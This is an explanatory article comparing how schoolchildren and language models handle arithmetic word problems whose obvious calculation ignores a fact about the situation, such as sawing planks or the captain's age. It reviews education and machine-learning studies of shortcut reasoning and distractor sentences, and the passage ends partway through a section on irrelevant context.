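# Shortcut reasoning in word problems: when language models combine the given numbers instead of modelling the situation

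## What is the difference between combining numbers and modelling a situation?

A word problem describes a situation in ordinary language and asks a question that the solver answers using mathematics. Researchers use word problems to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both schoolchildren and language models sometimes take the most noticeable numbers, apply the operation that the wording suggests, and overlook a fact about the situation that makes the calculation wrong. Machine learning researchers usually call this kind of strategy a shortcut, while education researchers call it direct translation.

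The best-known example is a problem that Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure published in 1994, in a study of Flemish schoolchildren aged 10 and 11. Steve has bought four planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many 1-metre planks can he saw from them? Combining the numbers gives 4 × 2.5 = 10. Modelling the situation gives 8, because each plank yields two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut, and two offcuts do not make a plank.

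For n planks of length L, sawn into pieces of length p, the two routes look like this:

- combining the numbers: n × L / p
- modelling the sawing: n × floor(L / p)

Here floor(x) is the largest whole number that does not exceed x. For Steve's planks, the first formula gives 4 × 2.5 / 1 = 10 and the second gives 4 × floor(2.5) = 4 × 2 = 8. The first result is too high by two because it includes the half metre left over from each of the four planks, 2 metres in total, as if the leftovers could be joined into two more 1-metre planks.

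If L is a whole multiple of p, nothing is left over and both formulas give the same answer, so four 3-metre planks yield 12 one-metre pieces. The first formula is also correct when the leftovers can be combined. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, point out that four containers holding 2.5 litres each fill ten 1-litre bottles. The numbers are the same as in the plank problem and the wording is nearly the same, but the correct answer is 10 instead of 8.

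Rounding the final result does not fix the shortcut. If Steve has three planks instead of four, the first formula gives 7.5, which can't be a number of planks. Rounding down gives 7, but the right answer is 6, because the number of pieces from each plank has to be rounded down before multiplying. A solver has no reason to round at that step without understanding that every plank leaves an unusable end.

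So a right answer is often weak evidence about how the solver got it. Someone who answers 12 for the 3-metre planks may have pictured the sawing or may have multiplied the first two numbers in the text. Even many more problems of this kind would not show which method the solver used, because both methods give the same answer.

A pupil can consider the situation and still write the wrong answer. In the 1994 study, a pupil who wrote 10 but added that Steve would have a hard time putting the half-metre pieces together got credit for a realistic reaction (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010, *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling*). That pupil had noticed the offcuts but wrote 10 anyway, perhaps because it seemed to be the answer the school wanted.

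### From the text to the answer

In most accounts of how people solve word problems, the solver builds two models before calculating. The first is a situation model, which represents the objects, events and limits that the text describes, and the solver forms it before choosing any operation. For the planks, it contains four separate pieces of wood, a saw, and the fact that sawn ends cannot be rejoined. The solver then derives a mathematical model, which is the equation or procedure that fits the situation, in this case n × floor(L / p). After calculating, the solver checks the result against the situation. Verschaffel and colleagues describe this process as a cycle because a result that makes no sense should send the solver back to an earlier step.

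The idea of a situation model came from research on reading and mental models in the early 1980s, and Kurt Reusser applied it to arithmetic around 1990. In *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020) describe how it gained support over the theory that Kintsch and Greeno proposed in 1985. In that theory, a reader turns the text into a list of propositions, and a phrase such as "have more than" triggers a stored template, which the reader fills with the numbers.

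Templates don't easily explain some of the findings that Gros and colleagues collect. In 1983, Hudson showed kindergarteners five birds and three worms. The children found it much easier to say how many birds wouldn't get a worm than how many more birds than worms there were, although the subtraction is the same. The easier question brings to mind birds going after worms, and the answer is the number of birds left without one.

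An experiment by Thevenot and Oakhill with adults is more telling, because only the numbers changed. Participants had to work out how many more marbles John and Tom had together than Paul. When John had 29, Tom 13 and Paul 26, they usually added the first two numbers and subtracted the third, which gives 16. When the numbers were 749, 323 and 746, they tended to work out that John had 3 more than Paul and add that to Tom's 323, which gives 326. If the words alone triggered the procedure, the size of the numbers should have made no difference. These adults seem to have mentally represented who owned what, and then calculated in whichever order was easier.

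Still, Gros and colleagues stress that knowledge of the world shapes a situation model, sometimes for the worse. In a 1998 study, Bassok, Chase and Martin gave people pairs of objects and asked them to make up problems. People mostly wrote division problems for tulips and vases and addition problems for tulips and daffodils. Mathematics textbooks paired objects with operations in much the same way. So world knowledge can itself serve as a cue. A solver who divides because the text mentions flowers and vases has used knowledge about vases but may not have modelled the situation.

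In direct translation, a solver goes straight from the numbers and keywords to an operation without building a model of the situation. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that this separates unsuccessful solvers from successful ones. Direct translation gives the wrong answer when a keyword suggests the wrong operation. For example, suppose Evelyn has 7 crayons, which is 3 more than Jenny has. How many does Jenny have? The word "more" suggests adding, which gives 10, but the correct answer is 4. Hegarty and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read and found that unsuccessful solvers spent a larger share of their looking on the numbers and on relational words like "more". A second experiment compared how well people remembered a problem's meaning with how well they remembered its exact wording. Such evidence is better than answers alone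 because it reflects part of the solving process, though where people look is only an indirect sign of what they are thinking.

### Standard and problematic problems

A standard problem can be solved by applying the obvious operation to the given numbers. In a problematic problem, that operation gives a wrong or meaningless answer because of a fact about the situation. The 1994 study used ten pairs, each matching a standard problem with a problematic one, and De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer quote one pair in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*. In the standard problem, Chris walks 8 kilometres in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, and the question is how far he walked. In the problematic one, Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8 kilometres from the same school, and the question is how far apart they live. The distance could be anything from 9 to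 25 kilometres, and adding the numbers gives the right answer only if their homes lie in exactly opposite directions from the school.

A solver may need the deciding fact before or after the calculation. If 450 soldiers have to travel in buses that hold 36 each, the division gives 12.5. That is clearly not a possible number of buses, and only at this point does the solver need to remember that buses come whole and order 13. But if Carl has 5 friends and Georges has 6, and they invite all of them to a joint party, the answer 11 assumes that the two boys have no friend in common. The solver has to think of that before adding, because nothing about the number 11 looks odd. Verschaffel and colleagues mention this difference in timing as one possible reason why pupils handle the bus type better. The planks problem resembles the party problem, since 10 is a plausible number of planks. In the most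 extreme cases the question has no answer at all, such as the one that gives the numbers of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age.

The plank problem also doesn't state that offcuts can't be joined together, just as a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash may not state that the car has to be there. The solver has to add such a fact from background knowledge or answer without it.

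This distinction matters for testing language models because the usual tests contain few problematic problems. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies of how models do on word problems. Of these, 146 used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems from researchers at OpenAI. When they drew 100 problems from it at random, 95 were standard. A high score on such a collection is good evidence that a model can carry out several steps of arithmetic in a sensible order. It is little evidence that the model formed a situation model, because combining the numbers can solve standard problems without one, as with the 3-metre planks.

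### Language models and learned shortcuts

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It splits a question, including any numbers, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Then it computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

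A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of prompting models for it. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a line such as "each plank gives two pieces" becomes part of the input for everything after it. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 (both 2025), is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

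Shortcut learning offers a general explanation of why a trained network would combine numbers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but fails when the stars appear where the moons used to be, because it learned the positions instead of the shapes.

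At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data did not show which rule the network's makers intended. Training problems can also fail to distinguish the two plank formulas. If every plank in them divides evenly, n × L / p always gives the right answer, so the problems provide no evidence for using the formula with the floor instead.

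Most of the cases in Geirhos and colleagues are image classifiers, such as those that recognised cows by the grass around them, but they also cite BERT, an early language model that used the mere presence of the word "not" to pick the right argument in a reasoning test. The comparison with present-day language models is looser, because their training text includes carpentry manuals and riddles as well as schoolbook sums, and so contains hints that wood and water behave differently. Whether a given model has used those hints needs to be tested.

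### Slips, misreadings and shortcuts

Not every wrong answer to a word problem comes from a shortcut. Mayer's 1992 scheme, reproduced in *The Development of Strategies for Solving Arithmetic Word Problems*, helps distinguish shortcuts from other errors. It divides solving a problem into translating the sentences, integrating them into one representation, planning a solution and executing the plan.

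An arithmetic slip is an error in executing, as when a solver pictures the planks properly but writes 4 × 2 and gets 6. A misreading is an error in translating. A solver who overlooks the word "each" and takes 2.5 metres to be the total length of the four planks may picture four boards of 62.5 centimetres and answer that Steve can't saw a single 1-metre plank. This solver has still built a coherent situation model, but of the wrong situation. A solver who takes the shortcut reads every word correctly and computes 4 × 2.5 correctly, but skips the integrating in between. Errors can also cancel out. A solver who takes the shortcut and drops the half from 2.5 will write 8, which is the correct answer, and get full marks.

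We can reasonably rule out weak arithmetic as the schoolchildren's main difficulty, because they got close to 100% of the matched standard problems right in the 1994 study.

Researchers who classify language models' errors do not always include a category for the shortcut. *Masked Thought* (2024), a paper on a method of training models for mathematics, uses four classes that go back to Wei and colleagues. Two are minor (a calculator error and one missing step) and two are serious (a misunderstanding of the question and steps that do not follow from one another). The answer 10 in the Steve problem could be placed in either group. The arithmetic is correct, but a judge could call the error minor because the solver missed one step, rounding 2.5 down to 2, or serious because the solver misunderstood what sawing involves. In *Masked Thought* the judge was a language model, GPT-4.

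Right answers raise a similar difficulty. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found faulty reasoning in only one. They attributed this to the difficulty of guessing the right number without answer options. That explains why lucky guesses are rare, but a shortcut on a standard problem doesn't depend on luck. It produces correct arithmetic, which a reader would judge to be sound reasoning.

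### Behaviour and internal computation

"Shortcut" therefore primarily describes a solver's behaviour. It means that the solver's answers follow n × L / p when the two formulas give different results. Geirhos and colleagues also define the term by behaviour, since they use "decision rule" to mean a relationship between input and output.

They also warn against assuming that similar performance implies a similar strategy. In one of their examples, rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were in fact smelling the paint. They advise crediting a network with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot adequately explain the result. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe while the evidence is thin, but it can't be used to establish what the network is doing. The warning applies to failures too, since a child and a language model may both answer 10 for quite different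 reasons.

Strohmaier and colleagues go beyond describing how language models behave. They argue that the models translate a problem directly into its solution, bypassing both the situation model and the mathematical model, because they only ever produce text from probabilities over tokens. This does not follow, because drawing tokens one at a time leaves open how the network arrived at the probabilities. A network that gives 8 a high probability for planks and 10 a high probability for water somehow distinguishes wood from water.

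Their own results give some reason to doubt the argument. On problems where real-world knowledge decides the answer, the share of responses that took the context into account rose from 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3, although both models generate text token by token. But the rise doesn't prove that o3 has situation models, because the classic problems have been in print for decades and a newer model may have seen more discussions of them.

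Fletcher's *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems* describes WORDPRO, a program that explicitly implements Kintsch and Greeno's theory, so anyone can read its code to see how it represents a set of marbles. A trained language model has no such code showing how it represents the objects in a problem. To find out whether anything in it functions as a situation model, researchers have to measure its internal states while it processes the problem, or alter those states and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

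## Do schoolchildren and language models make the same mistakes?

Education researchers studied this shortcut in children for decades before language models could be tested on the same problems. The best-known study came from the elementary-school team at the IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. The team took for granted that pupils consider whether the numbers in a problem fit the question, and one member checked this by giving 97 pupils the following problem: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat, so how old is the captain? The team reported in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) that 76 of the 97 worked out an age from the numbers.

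That is 78%, so the figure later authors usually quote is correct. The pupils were in CE1 and CE2, the second and third years of French primary school, when most children are 7 to 9. Strohmaier and colleagues give the correct percentage but describe the children as first- and second-graders.

The team then wrote six more problems of this kind and tried them in 13 classes. In one, a sheepfold holds 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and the question is the shepherd's age. In another, a classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables, and the question is the teacher's age. Every problem came with the question "What do you think of this problem?", which gave pupils a place to write down any doubts. In the table below, CE means the two school years just mentioned, and CM means the last two years of primary school.

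| Response | CE (171 pupils) | CM (118 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age and expressed no doubt | 127 | 23 |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 | 13 |
| Wrote that the question has no answer | 20 | 74 |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Handed in a blank sheet | 8 | 3 |

The team sum this up by saying that about three quarters of the younger pupils and about a third of the older ones found "the captain's age". These fractions aren't comparable, because the first leaves out pupils who calculated an age but expressed doubt, and the second includes them. If we count everyone who calculated an age, the shares are 84% and 31%.

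The children paid some attention to the text. In one class of 28, nine pupils refused to give a captain's age when 10 of his 36 sheep fell into the water, but then multiplied 7 by 4 and said the teacher was 28. One of them, Peter, found the teacher problem less silly than the captain problem. An older pupil whom the team interviewed about the shepherd had considered three operations. Adding gave 130 and subtracting gave 120, both "a bit big", but dividing gave 25, which seemed all right. This pupil used knowledge of the world to choose between operations, but didn't ask whether any operation on sheep and dogs could give a person's age.

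### Problems that do have an answer

The captain problem is an extreme case because any numerical answer is wrong. In the early 1990s, Brian Greer in Northern Ireland and Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure in Flanders ran parallel studies with problems that do have sensible answers, like the one about Steve's planks. Greer's pupils were 13 and 14 years old, and the 75 Flemish pupils were 10 and 11. Both groups took a written test in an ordinary mathematics lesson, with these problems mixed among standard ones.

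De Corte and colleagues report that only 17% of the reactions to the problematic problems in the Flemish study were realistic, even though a wrong answer with a sceptical comment next to it counted as realistic. Two of the ten problems had 49% and 59% realistic reactions, and the other eight had between 0% and 17%.

Researchers repeated the test in Germany, Hungary, Japan, Switzerland, Venezuela, China and elsewhere. Some expected their own pupils to do better and were disappointed. In every country, the easiest problematic problems were those that required pupils to interpret a remainder, such as finding the number of buses for 450 soldiers. In Hungary, 19% of the boys but only 8% of the girls reacted realistically to the planks problem. According to Verschaffel and colleagues, Csíkos, who ran that study, thought that boys of this age might have more experience of sawing. If he is right,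 some of these errors come from not knowing the relevant fact rather than from knowing it and leaving it out.

The bus problem is older than the Flemish study. It comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of schoolchildren across the United States, and Carpenter and colleagues drew attention to it in 1983. A pupil who writes "12 remainder 18" has done the arithmetic but hasn't said how many buses are needed.

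Pupils also assume that quantities are proportional when they are not, a habit De Bock, Van Dooren and colleagues have studied separately. A quantity f is proportional to x if multiplying x by any factor k multiplies f by the same factor, so that f(kx) = k × f(x). In one of the Flemish problems, a flask fills from a tap at a constant rate, and pupils must work out how deep the water will be after 30 seconds if it is 4 cm deep after 10. Tripling gives 12 cm, which is right if the flask has straight sides. But if the flask were a cone standing on its tip, the volume would grow with the cube of the depth, and the water would be only about 5.8 cm deep (4 times the cube root of 3). In another problem from this literature, Sven's record for 50 metres breaststroke is 54 seconds, and pupils must find his time over 200 metres. Multiplying by four gives 216 seconds, but Sven would have to keep up his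 record pace for the full 200 metres to swim that time.

Assuming proportionality is often right, for instance when working out the price of 30 apples from the price of 10, so the habit does no harm on standard problems.

### Why do pupils do it?

One explanation is that children are following the unwritten rules of the classroom. De Corte and colleagues list several: every problem makes sense and has exactly one correct answer, which is a number; you get it by operating on the numbers in the text, almost certainly all of them; and it doesn't matter much if the story contradicts everyday life. When an interviewer asked a 13-year-old in Northern Ireland why she had left out realistic considerations, she replied that she knew all these things but would never think to include them, because "Math isn't about things like that."

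Teachers seem to follow similar rules. Verschaffel, De Corte and Borghart (1997) gave 332 student teachers 14 word problems, half of them problematic, and 52% of the answers to the problematic ones were unrealistic. When the student teachers marked pupils' answers, they accepted 56% of the unrealistic answers as correct but only 47% of the realistic ones.

An experiment by DeFranco and Curcio with 20 sixth-graders supports this explanation. In an interview about word problems, the pupils had to find how many 40-seat buses were needed to carry 328 senior citizens. Only two gave a realistic answer. The same pupils then had to order minivans for a class party by telephone, using a practice phone and a sheet of facts, and 16 of them ordered a sensible number. These 16 had the knowledge the bus problem requires. However, the study was small, and the two tasks differed in more than their setting.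 The phone call always came after the bus problem, and someone ordering vehicles has to name a whole number.

Warnings have increased realistic answers much less than the telephone did. In Japan, Yoshida and colleagues told some pupils beforehand that the test contained tricky problems, and 20% of their reactions were realistic, against 15% without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Chinese pupils reached 21% with a warning and 28% when the test sheet asked them to consider the real-life situation behind each problem. These results count against the idea that pupils picture the situation properly and only keep quiet about it, because permission to speak up should then have produced many more realistic answers. De Corte and colleagues conclude that the belief in the rules must be very strong, but many pupils may never have pictured the offcuts at all.

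The rival explanation, direct translation, would predict this, since it holds that solvers are not suppressing a situation model they would use if permitted. The eye-tracking work of Hegarty, Mayer and Monk supports it. But their participants were undergraduates, and the difficulty of the problems came from a misleading word. Nothing in the wording of the captain problem suggests adding, and the pupil who tried three operations on the shepherd's animals wasn't following a cue word either.

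I don't think the evidence requires choosing between the two explanations. The classroom rules explain why a pupil would be content not to think about the situation, and direct translation describes what the pupil does instead. They differ over how much the pupil has understood when writing the answer, and that probably varies between pupils. In the Grenoble data, 16 of the 143 younger pupils who calculated an age also expressed doubt, as did 13 of the 36 older ones. At least a third of those older pupils knew that something was wrong and calculated anyway. The true share may be higher, since a pupil can have doubts without writing them down.

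The role of schooling is also less clear than the classroom-rules explanation suggests. Radatz found in 1983 that the share of children who tried to solve nonsensical problems rose between kindergarten and the fourth grade, as expected if school teaches the habit. In Grenoble, however, the share fell sharply towards the end of primary school, and Chinese pupils also got better at problematic problems with age. Teaching can still change the behaviour. Verschaffel and De Corte gave one class of fifth-graders a short course of five units, in which the pupils discussed realistic problems in groups and agreed on new standards for a good answer. Afterwards, these pupils did better than two classes that followed the ordinary curriculum.

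### Adults who calculate when there is nothing to calculate

Adults do something similar. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, asked people how many cubic feet of dirt there are in an empty box 3 feet deep, 3 feet wide and 3 feet long. Of 102 respondents, 54% answered 27 and 26% answered zero.

The main experiments tested whether harder arithmetic makes people more or less likely to do a needless calculation. In one problem, Joey buys a pack of chips at a shop where a bottle of water costs $3.00, a pack of chips $1.00 and a pack of gum $2.00, and the question is how much he spent. The answer is $1.00, but 23% of participants added all three prices. With prices of $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70, the share rose to 37%. In another problem, Billy has 4 pens and gives away 2 pencils, and the question is how many pens he has left. Here 10% subtracted, and 27%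 did so when the numbers were 28 and 9. A third problem, about packing toilet paper into boxes and crates, showed a similar increase, from 7% to 24%. This first experiment had 1,794 participants, and 91% of all errors were the exact number that the needless calculation produces.

That last figure rules out ordinary carelessness, because people who add three awkward prices are making an effort. Lawson and colleagues think arithmetic that is easy enough to do but hard enough to be satisfying distracts people from working out what the question is. In supplementary studies they tried nine more problems. Seven showed the same pattern, but it was statistically significant in only three of those.

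Perhaps participants assume, as pupils do, that whoever wrote the problem included the numbers for a purpose. To weaken that assumption, the researchers had 602 people choose the prices themselves from a menu before reading the problem. Needless addition was even more common, with 53% adding the round prices and 68% the awkward ones, so the assumption can't easily explain the whole effect. Still, the participants were paid less than 50 cents for an online survey, and all had been to school, so low effort or habits learned at school may have contributed.

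### Which childlike errors did earlier models make?

Language models' training text includes a great deal of material from classrooms. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal et al., 2024) tested whether models find the same problems difficult as children do. It used models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. All of these have long been superseded, so the results describe older models, but the method is still worth knowing. For each test, a program generated 500 pairs of new problems, with the two problems in each pair differing in only one respect. Because the problems were new, the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

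They tested three patterns that are well established in children:

- Consistent wording is easier. Children do better when a keyword suggests the right operation than when it misleads, as "more" does in the problem about Evelyn's crayons.
- Giving is easier than comparing. Children find it easier to work out what Alice has left after giving away 3 apples than how many Bob has if he has 3 fewer than Alice, although both come down to the same subtraction.
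- Carrying is harder. A sum in which a digit moves to the next column, or a subtraction that requires borrowing, causes more errors.

The models shared the first two patterns. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4 Turbo solved 90.4% of the problems with consistent wording but 72.4% of those with inconsistent wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems about giving and 91.4% of those about comparing. Across all models and prompts, wording had a statistically significant effect in 20 of 23 tests. Step-by-step prompting raised most scores but usually widened the gap. Carrying made a significant difference in only one of 23 tests, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 99.6% of the problems with or without it.

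Opedal and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the childlike patterns from text that people wrote. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they looked at three public collections of word problems. They found 15 comparison problems with consistent wording and 3 with inconsistent wording, which are tiny numbers but fit that explanation. Problems about giving outnumbered comparison problems by about 14 to 1. Carrying is hard for people partly because it strains their working memory, a limitation that a network may not have.

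These results don't establish that the models were translating cue words directly, because the study measured how many answers were correct but didn't count how many errors matched the number obtained by following the misleading word. Lewis and Mayer, who described the wording effect in 1987, proposed a different explanation in which a solver has to turn the inconsistent sentence around before using it and can make a mistake in doing so. A solver who builds a situation model could make that mistake too. Lawson and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their study of adults by counting needless sums separately from other errors.

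### Classic problems, newer models

The main source on the classic problematic problems is Strohmaier and colleagues. Their group includes Verschaffel, Greer and Van Dooren, so some of the people who wrote the problems for children also helped test them on language models.

The researchers first reviewed what others had tested. A database search in January 2025 produced 1,061 papers and preprints on language models and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini screened each abstract ten times, and the researchers dropped the 383 papers that it rejected every time. They went through the rest by hand and kept 213 studies, 170 of them from 2024 alone. These studies used 84 collections of word problems, but only three studies used classic tasks from research on mathematics education, the kind on which children go wrong.

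For their own test, they put together 287 problems: 100 from GSM8K, 100 from SVAMP (a collection of short problems made by varying existing ones), 48 from mathematics education, and 39 from the classic studies, including the captain and planks problems. They sorted these into four types. There were 213 standard problems and 27 "contextual" ones, like the planks problem, where calculating with the given numbers leads to an unrealistic answer. Another 20 were "weird", with an odd story but a sound calculation, such as one about the last 27 unicorns in the world. The remaining 27 were "non-sensical", with missing information or an impossible situation.

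Five OpenAI models answered each problem five times, which makes 7,175 answers. The only instruction was "You're solving a mathematical word problem". The first author read every answer and placed it in one of five categories:

- Wrong: the model used the wrong numbers or operation, or miscalculated.
- Solved: it calculated with the given numbers and made no comment. For instance, o3 worked out what Lewis would save in a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which is almost 23 years.
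- Noticed: it remarked on the difficulty but calculated anyway. GPT-4.1 found that Jill had −3 peaches, called this unusual and carried on.
- Addressed: it adapted the problem or made a sensible assumption. o3 expected sales of about zero Christmas cards in the three months after December.
- Declined: it replied that the question has no meaningful answer.

A second person checked 8% of the answers and mostly agreed. An answer to a contextual problem counted as acceptable only if it addressed the problem, while an answer to a non-sensical problem could either address or decline it. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

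| Problems | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 78.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| GSM8K | 82.6 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematics education | 79.2 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Classic problematic problems | 51.3 | 56.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

o3 solved all 213 standard problems in all five attempts. Scores on the classic problematic problems rose a lot between GPT-3.5-turbo and o3, then levelled off. o3 and GPT-5 differ by half a percentage point, which is one answer out of 195. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results don't cover the models of 2026.

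In the table, the three strongest models did worse on the easy SVAMP problems than on GSM8K, probably because 9 of the 100 SVAMP problems are nonsensical. A model that solved the other 91 and failed those nine would score 91%, close to what all three scored.

The models mostly avoided the mistake that made the Grenoble study famous. They declined to answer about a third of the non-sensical problems, mainly questions like the captain's age, where the numbers obviously have nothing to do with the question. They did worse when the defect was less obvious. o3 calculated an answer in 29% of its attempts at non-sensical problems, and in another 16% it noticed the difficulty without resolving it. In one of Greer's contextual problems, a man needs to stretch a rope between two poles 12 metres apart and has only pieces 1.5 metres long. Dividing gives 8 pieces, but the knots use up rope, so he needs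 more. GPT-5 gave the only right answer in 25 attempts by the five models.

The Flemish pupils' 17% and GPT-5's 80% come from different sets of problems and different scoring rules. The rules were stricter for the models, since pupils got credit for answering 10 planks if they added a sceptical comment, and models didn't. So even GPT-3.5-turbo probably did much better than the pupils. But the captain and planks problems may have been in the models' training data, whereas the pupils were seeing them for the first time.

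### Do the models make sense of the problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems", based partly on how the models generate text. In their example, a model that completes "three plus two is" hasn't calculated anything and has only learned that "five" usually comes next. Learning the usual next word can't fully explain how models do arithmetic, because GPT-4 Turbo solved nearly all of Opedal and colleagues' three-digit problems. A program had just written those problems, so there was no usual next word for the model to learn. It must have learned something more general, and generating one token at a time doesn't rule out a situation model being part of it.

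The errors are better evidence, because a solver who always pictured the situation and compared the result with it would not multiply out a 23-year harvest season. The results show that, as of 2025, the models did not reliably check their answers against the situation, and that this barely lowered their scores on standard problems.

But Strohmaier and colleagues also claim that a model works with the given numbers whenever a problem looks standard, and takes the context into account only if it can't solve the problem otherwise. Their own results on contextual problems contradict this. By their definition, a solver can calculate an answer to such a problem from the given numbers (10 planks, for example), yet o3 took the context into account in 85% of its answers. Familiarity with the problems could explain some of this. The researchers guarded against that for 20 published problems from PISA,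 the international test of 15-year-olds, by writing versions with the same mathematics in a new setting, and o3 got all of those right too. They did not do the same for the planks or rope problems, so we can't tell whether o3 understood the classic problems or recalled them.

This field also treats children and machines inconsistently. De Corte and colleagues concluded that pupils who ignored reality had no cognitive deficit, because the strategy is a sensible response to a school that mostly rewards it. From similar errors in models, Strohmaier and colleagues concluded that the models lack the ability to take reality into account. The conclusion about children had some independent support from the interviews and from the sixth-graders who ordered the right number of minivans. The test of the models had no such comparison, since every problem came with the same instruction, which introduced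 it as a mathematical word problem.

Strohmaier and colleagues mention a second cause, which fits the children's case rather well. The collections that developers use to train and test models consist mostly of problems with one definite numerical answer, and few examples teach a model to question or decline a problem. They also think it very likely that models would do better on problematic problems with training or prompts that encouraged them to check. If so, a model that calculates a shepherd's age may be doing what its training rewarded, much like a pupil who does what the teacher marks as correct. We can't tell from the calculation alone how much of the situation either of them has represented.

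## What happens when a problem gives too many numbers or too few?

The answer to the planks problem depends on a fact the solver has to supply, which is that offcuts can't be joined. Other problems contain everything a careful reader needs to see that the obvious calculation is wrong. Some of these include a distractor, a detail (often a number) that has no bearing on the answer. Others leave out a number needed to answer the question. Neither kind requires knowing anything about saws or buses, so a lack of real-world knowledge can't explain a wrong answer.

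### Deleting the question

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, removed the question from word problems. They tested an older kind of solver, a neural network that learns from a few thousand word problems to turn a text into an equation, which a program then evaluates. With the question left in, the best of these solvers, Graph2Tree, solved 88.7% of the problems in the MAWPS collection and 82.2% of those in ASDiv-A.

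The researchers trained the solvers normally, then deleted the question from every test problem. A problem might then say only that Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. Graph2Tree still produced the expected answer for 77.7% of the problems in MAWPS and 64.4% of those in ASDiv-A. Always choosing the most common form of equation would have scored only 17.7% and 21.2%, respectively.

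This shows that most problems in these collections can be answered from the story alone, and that solvers with ordinary training had learned to do so. It doesn't show that the solvers ignored the question when there was one. With the question restored, Graph2Tree solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it got wrong without it, and these made up roughly a quarter of its correct answers. A solver that guesses the question could also still have a situation model, since a person who pictures Jack handing over 3 pens would probably guess that the question is how many he has left.

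In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues built a network that received the words of a problem without their order, so it could not distinguish Jack giving pens to Mary from Mary giving pens to Jack. It still solved 77.9% of the problems in MAWPS and 51.2% of those in ASDiv-A. They found that it usually relied on a single word. For a problem in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, the network put all its weight on "every" and multiplied, which gives the correct answer, 24. The researchers then changed the problem so that John delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and asked for the number of houses. The network multiplied again and got 72 instead of 8. Patel and colleagues argue that a solver this crude can get a good score, though they add that other solvers need not work this way.

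SVAMP is a collection of word problems made by varying 100 problems from ASDiv-A. Some variations change only the question. If Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5 and Jack gives her 3, Jack ends up with 5 pens and Mary with 8, so a solver that ignores the question can't get both answers right. Other variations change the story, for example by having Mary give the 3 pens to Jack, who then has 11. A third group keeps the answer the same but reorders the text or adds an irrelevant fact, such as how many pencils Dorothy already had when the question is how many Jack has left after giving her some.

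None of the 1,000 resulting problems needs more than two operations, but Graph2Tree solved only 43.8% of them. It solved 78.3% of the problems with two numbers in the text and 25.4% of those with three. A solver given two numbers only has to choose an operation, but a third number means it also has to work out which numbers belong together, or which one to leave out. The published figures imply that Graph2Tree solved about 26% of the 281 problems with an added irrelevant fact.

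Scores from Strohmaier and colleagues' test show that SVAMP is no longer difficult, but researchers went on to test large language models in the same way, by adding one irrelevant fact to a problem that the model can already solve.

### Adding an irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each problem. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The inserted sentence is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't affect Jessica's age now.

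A program produced the sentences from templates, which let the researchers vary three things separately:

- The topic: the sentence could fit the story or be about something else entirely, such as a person's shoe size.
- The people: it could mention a relative or neighbour of someone in the story, or a stranger.
- The number: it could be of similar size to a number in the problem or its solution (between a tenth and ten times as large), or of a very different size.

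This gave 58,052 problems, of which the researchers used a random 4,000. They tested two models of the GPT-3 family, so the results are dated. With a chain-of-thought prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with the extra sentence. The newer text-davinci-003 solved 80% and 68.4%, respectively.

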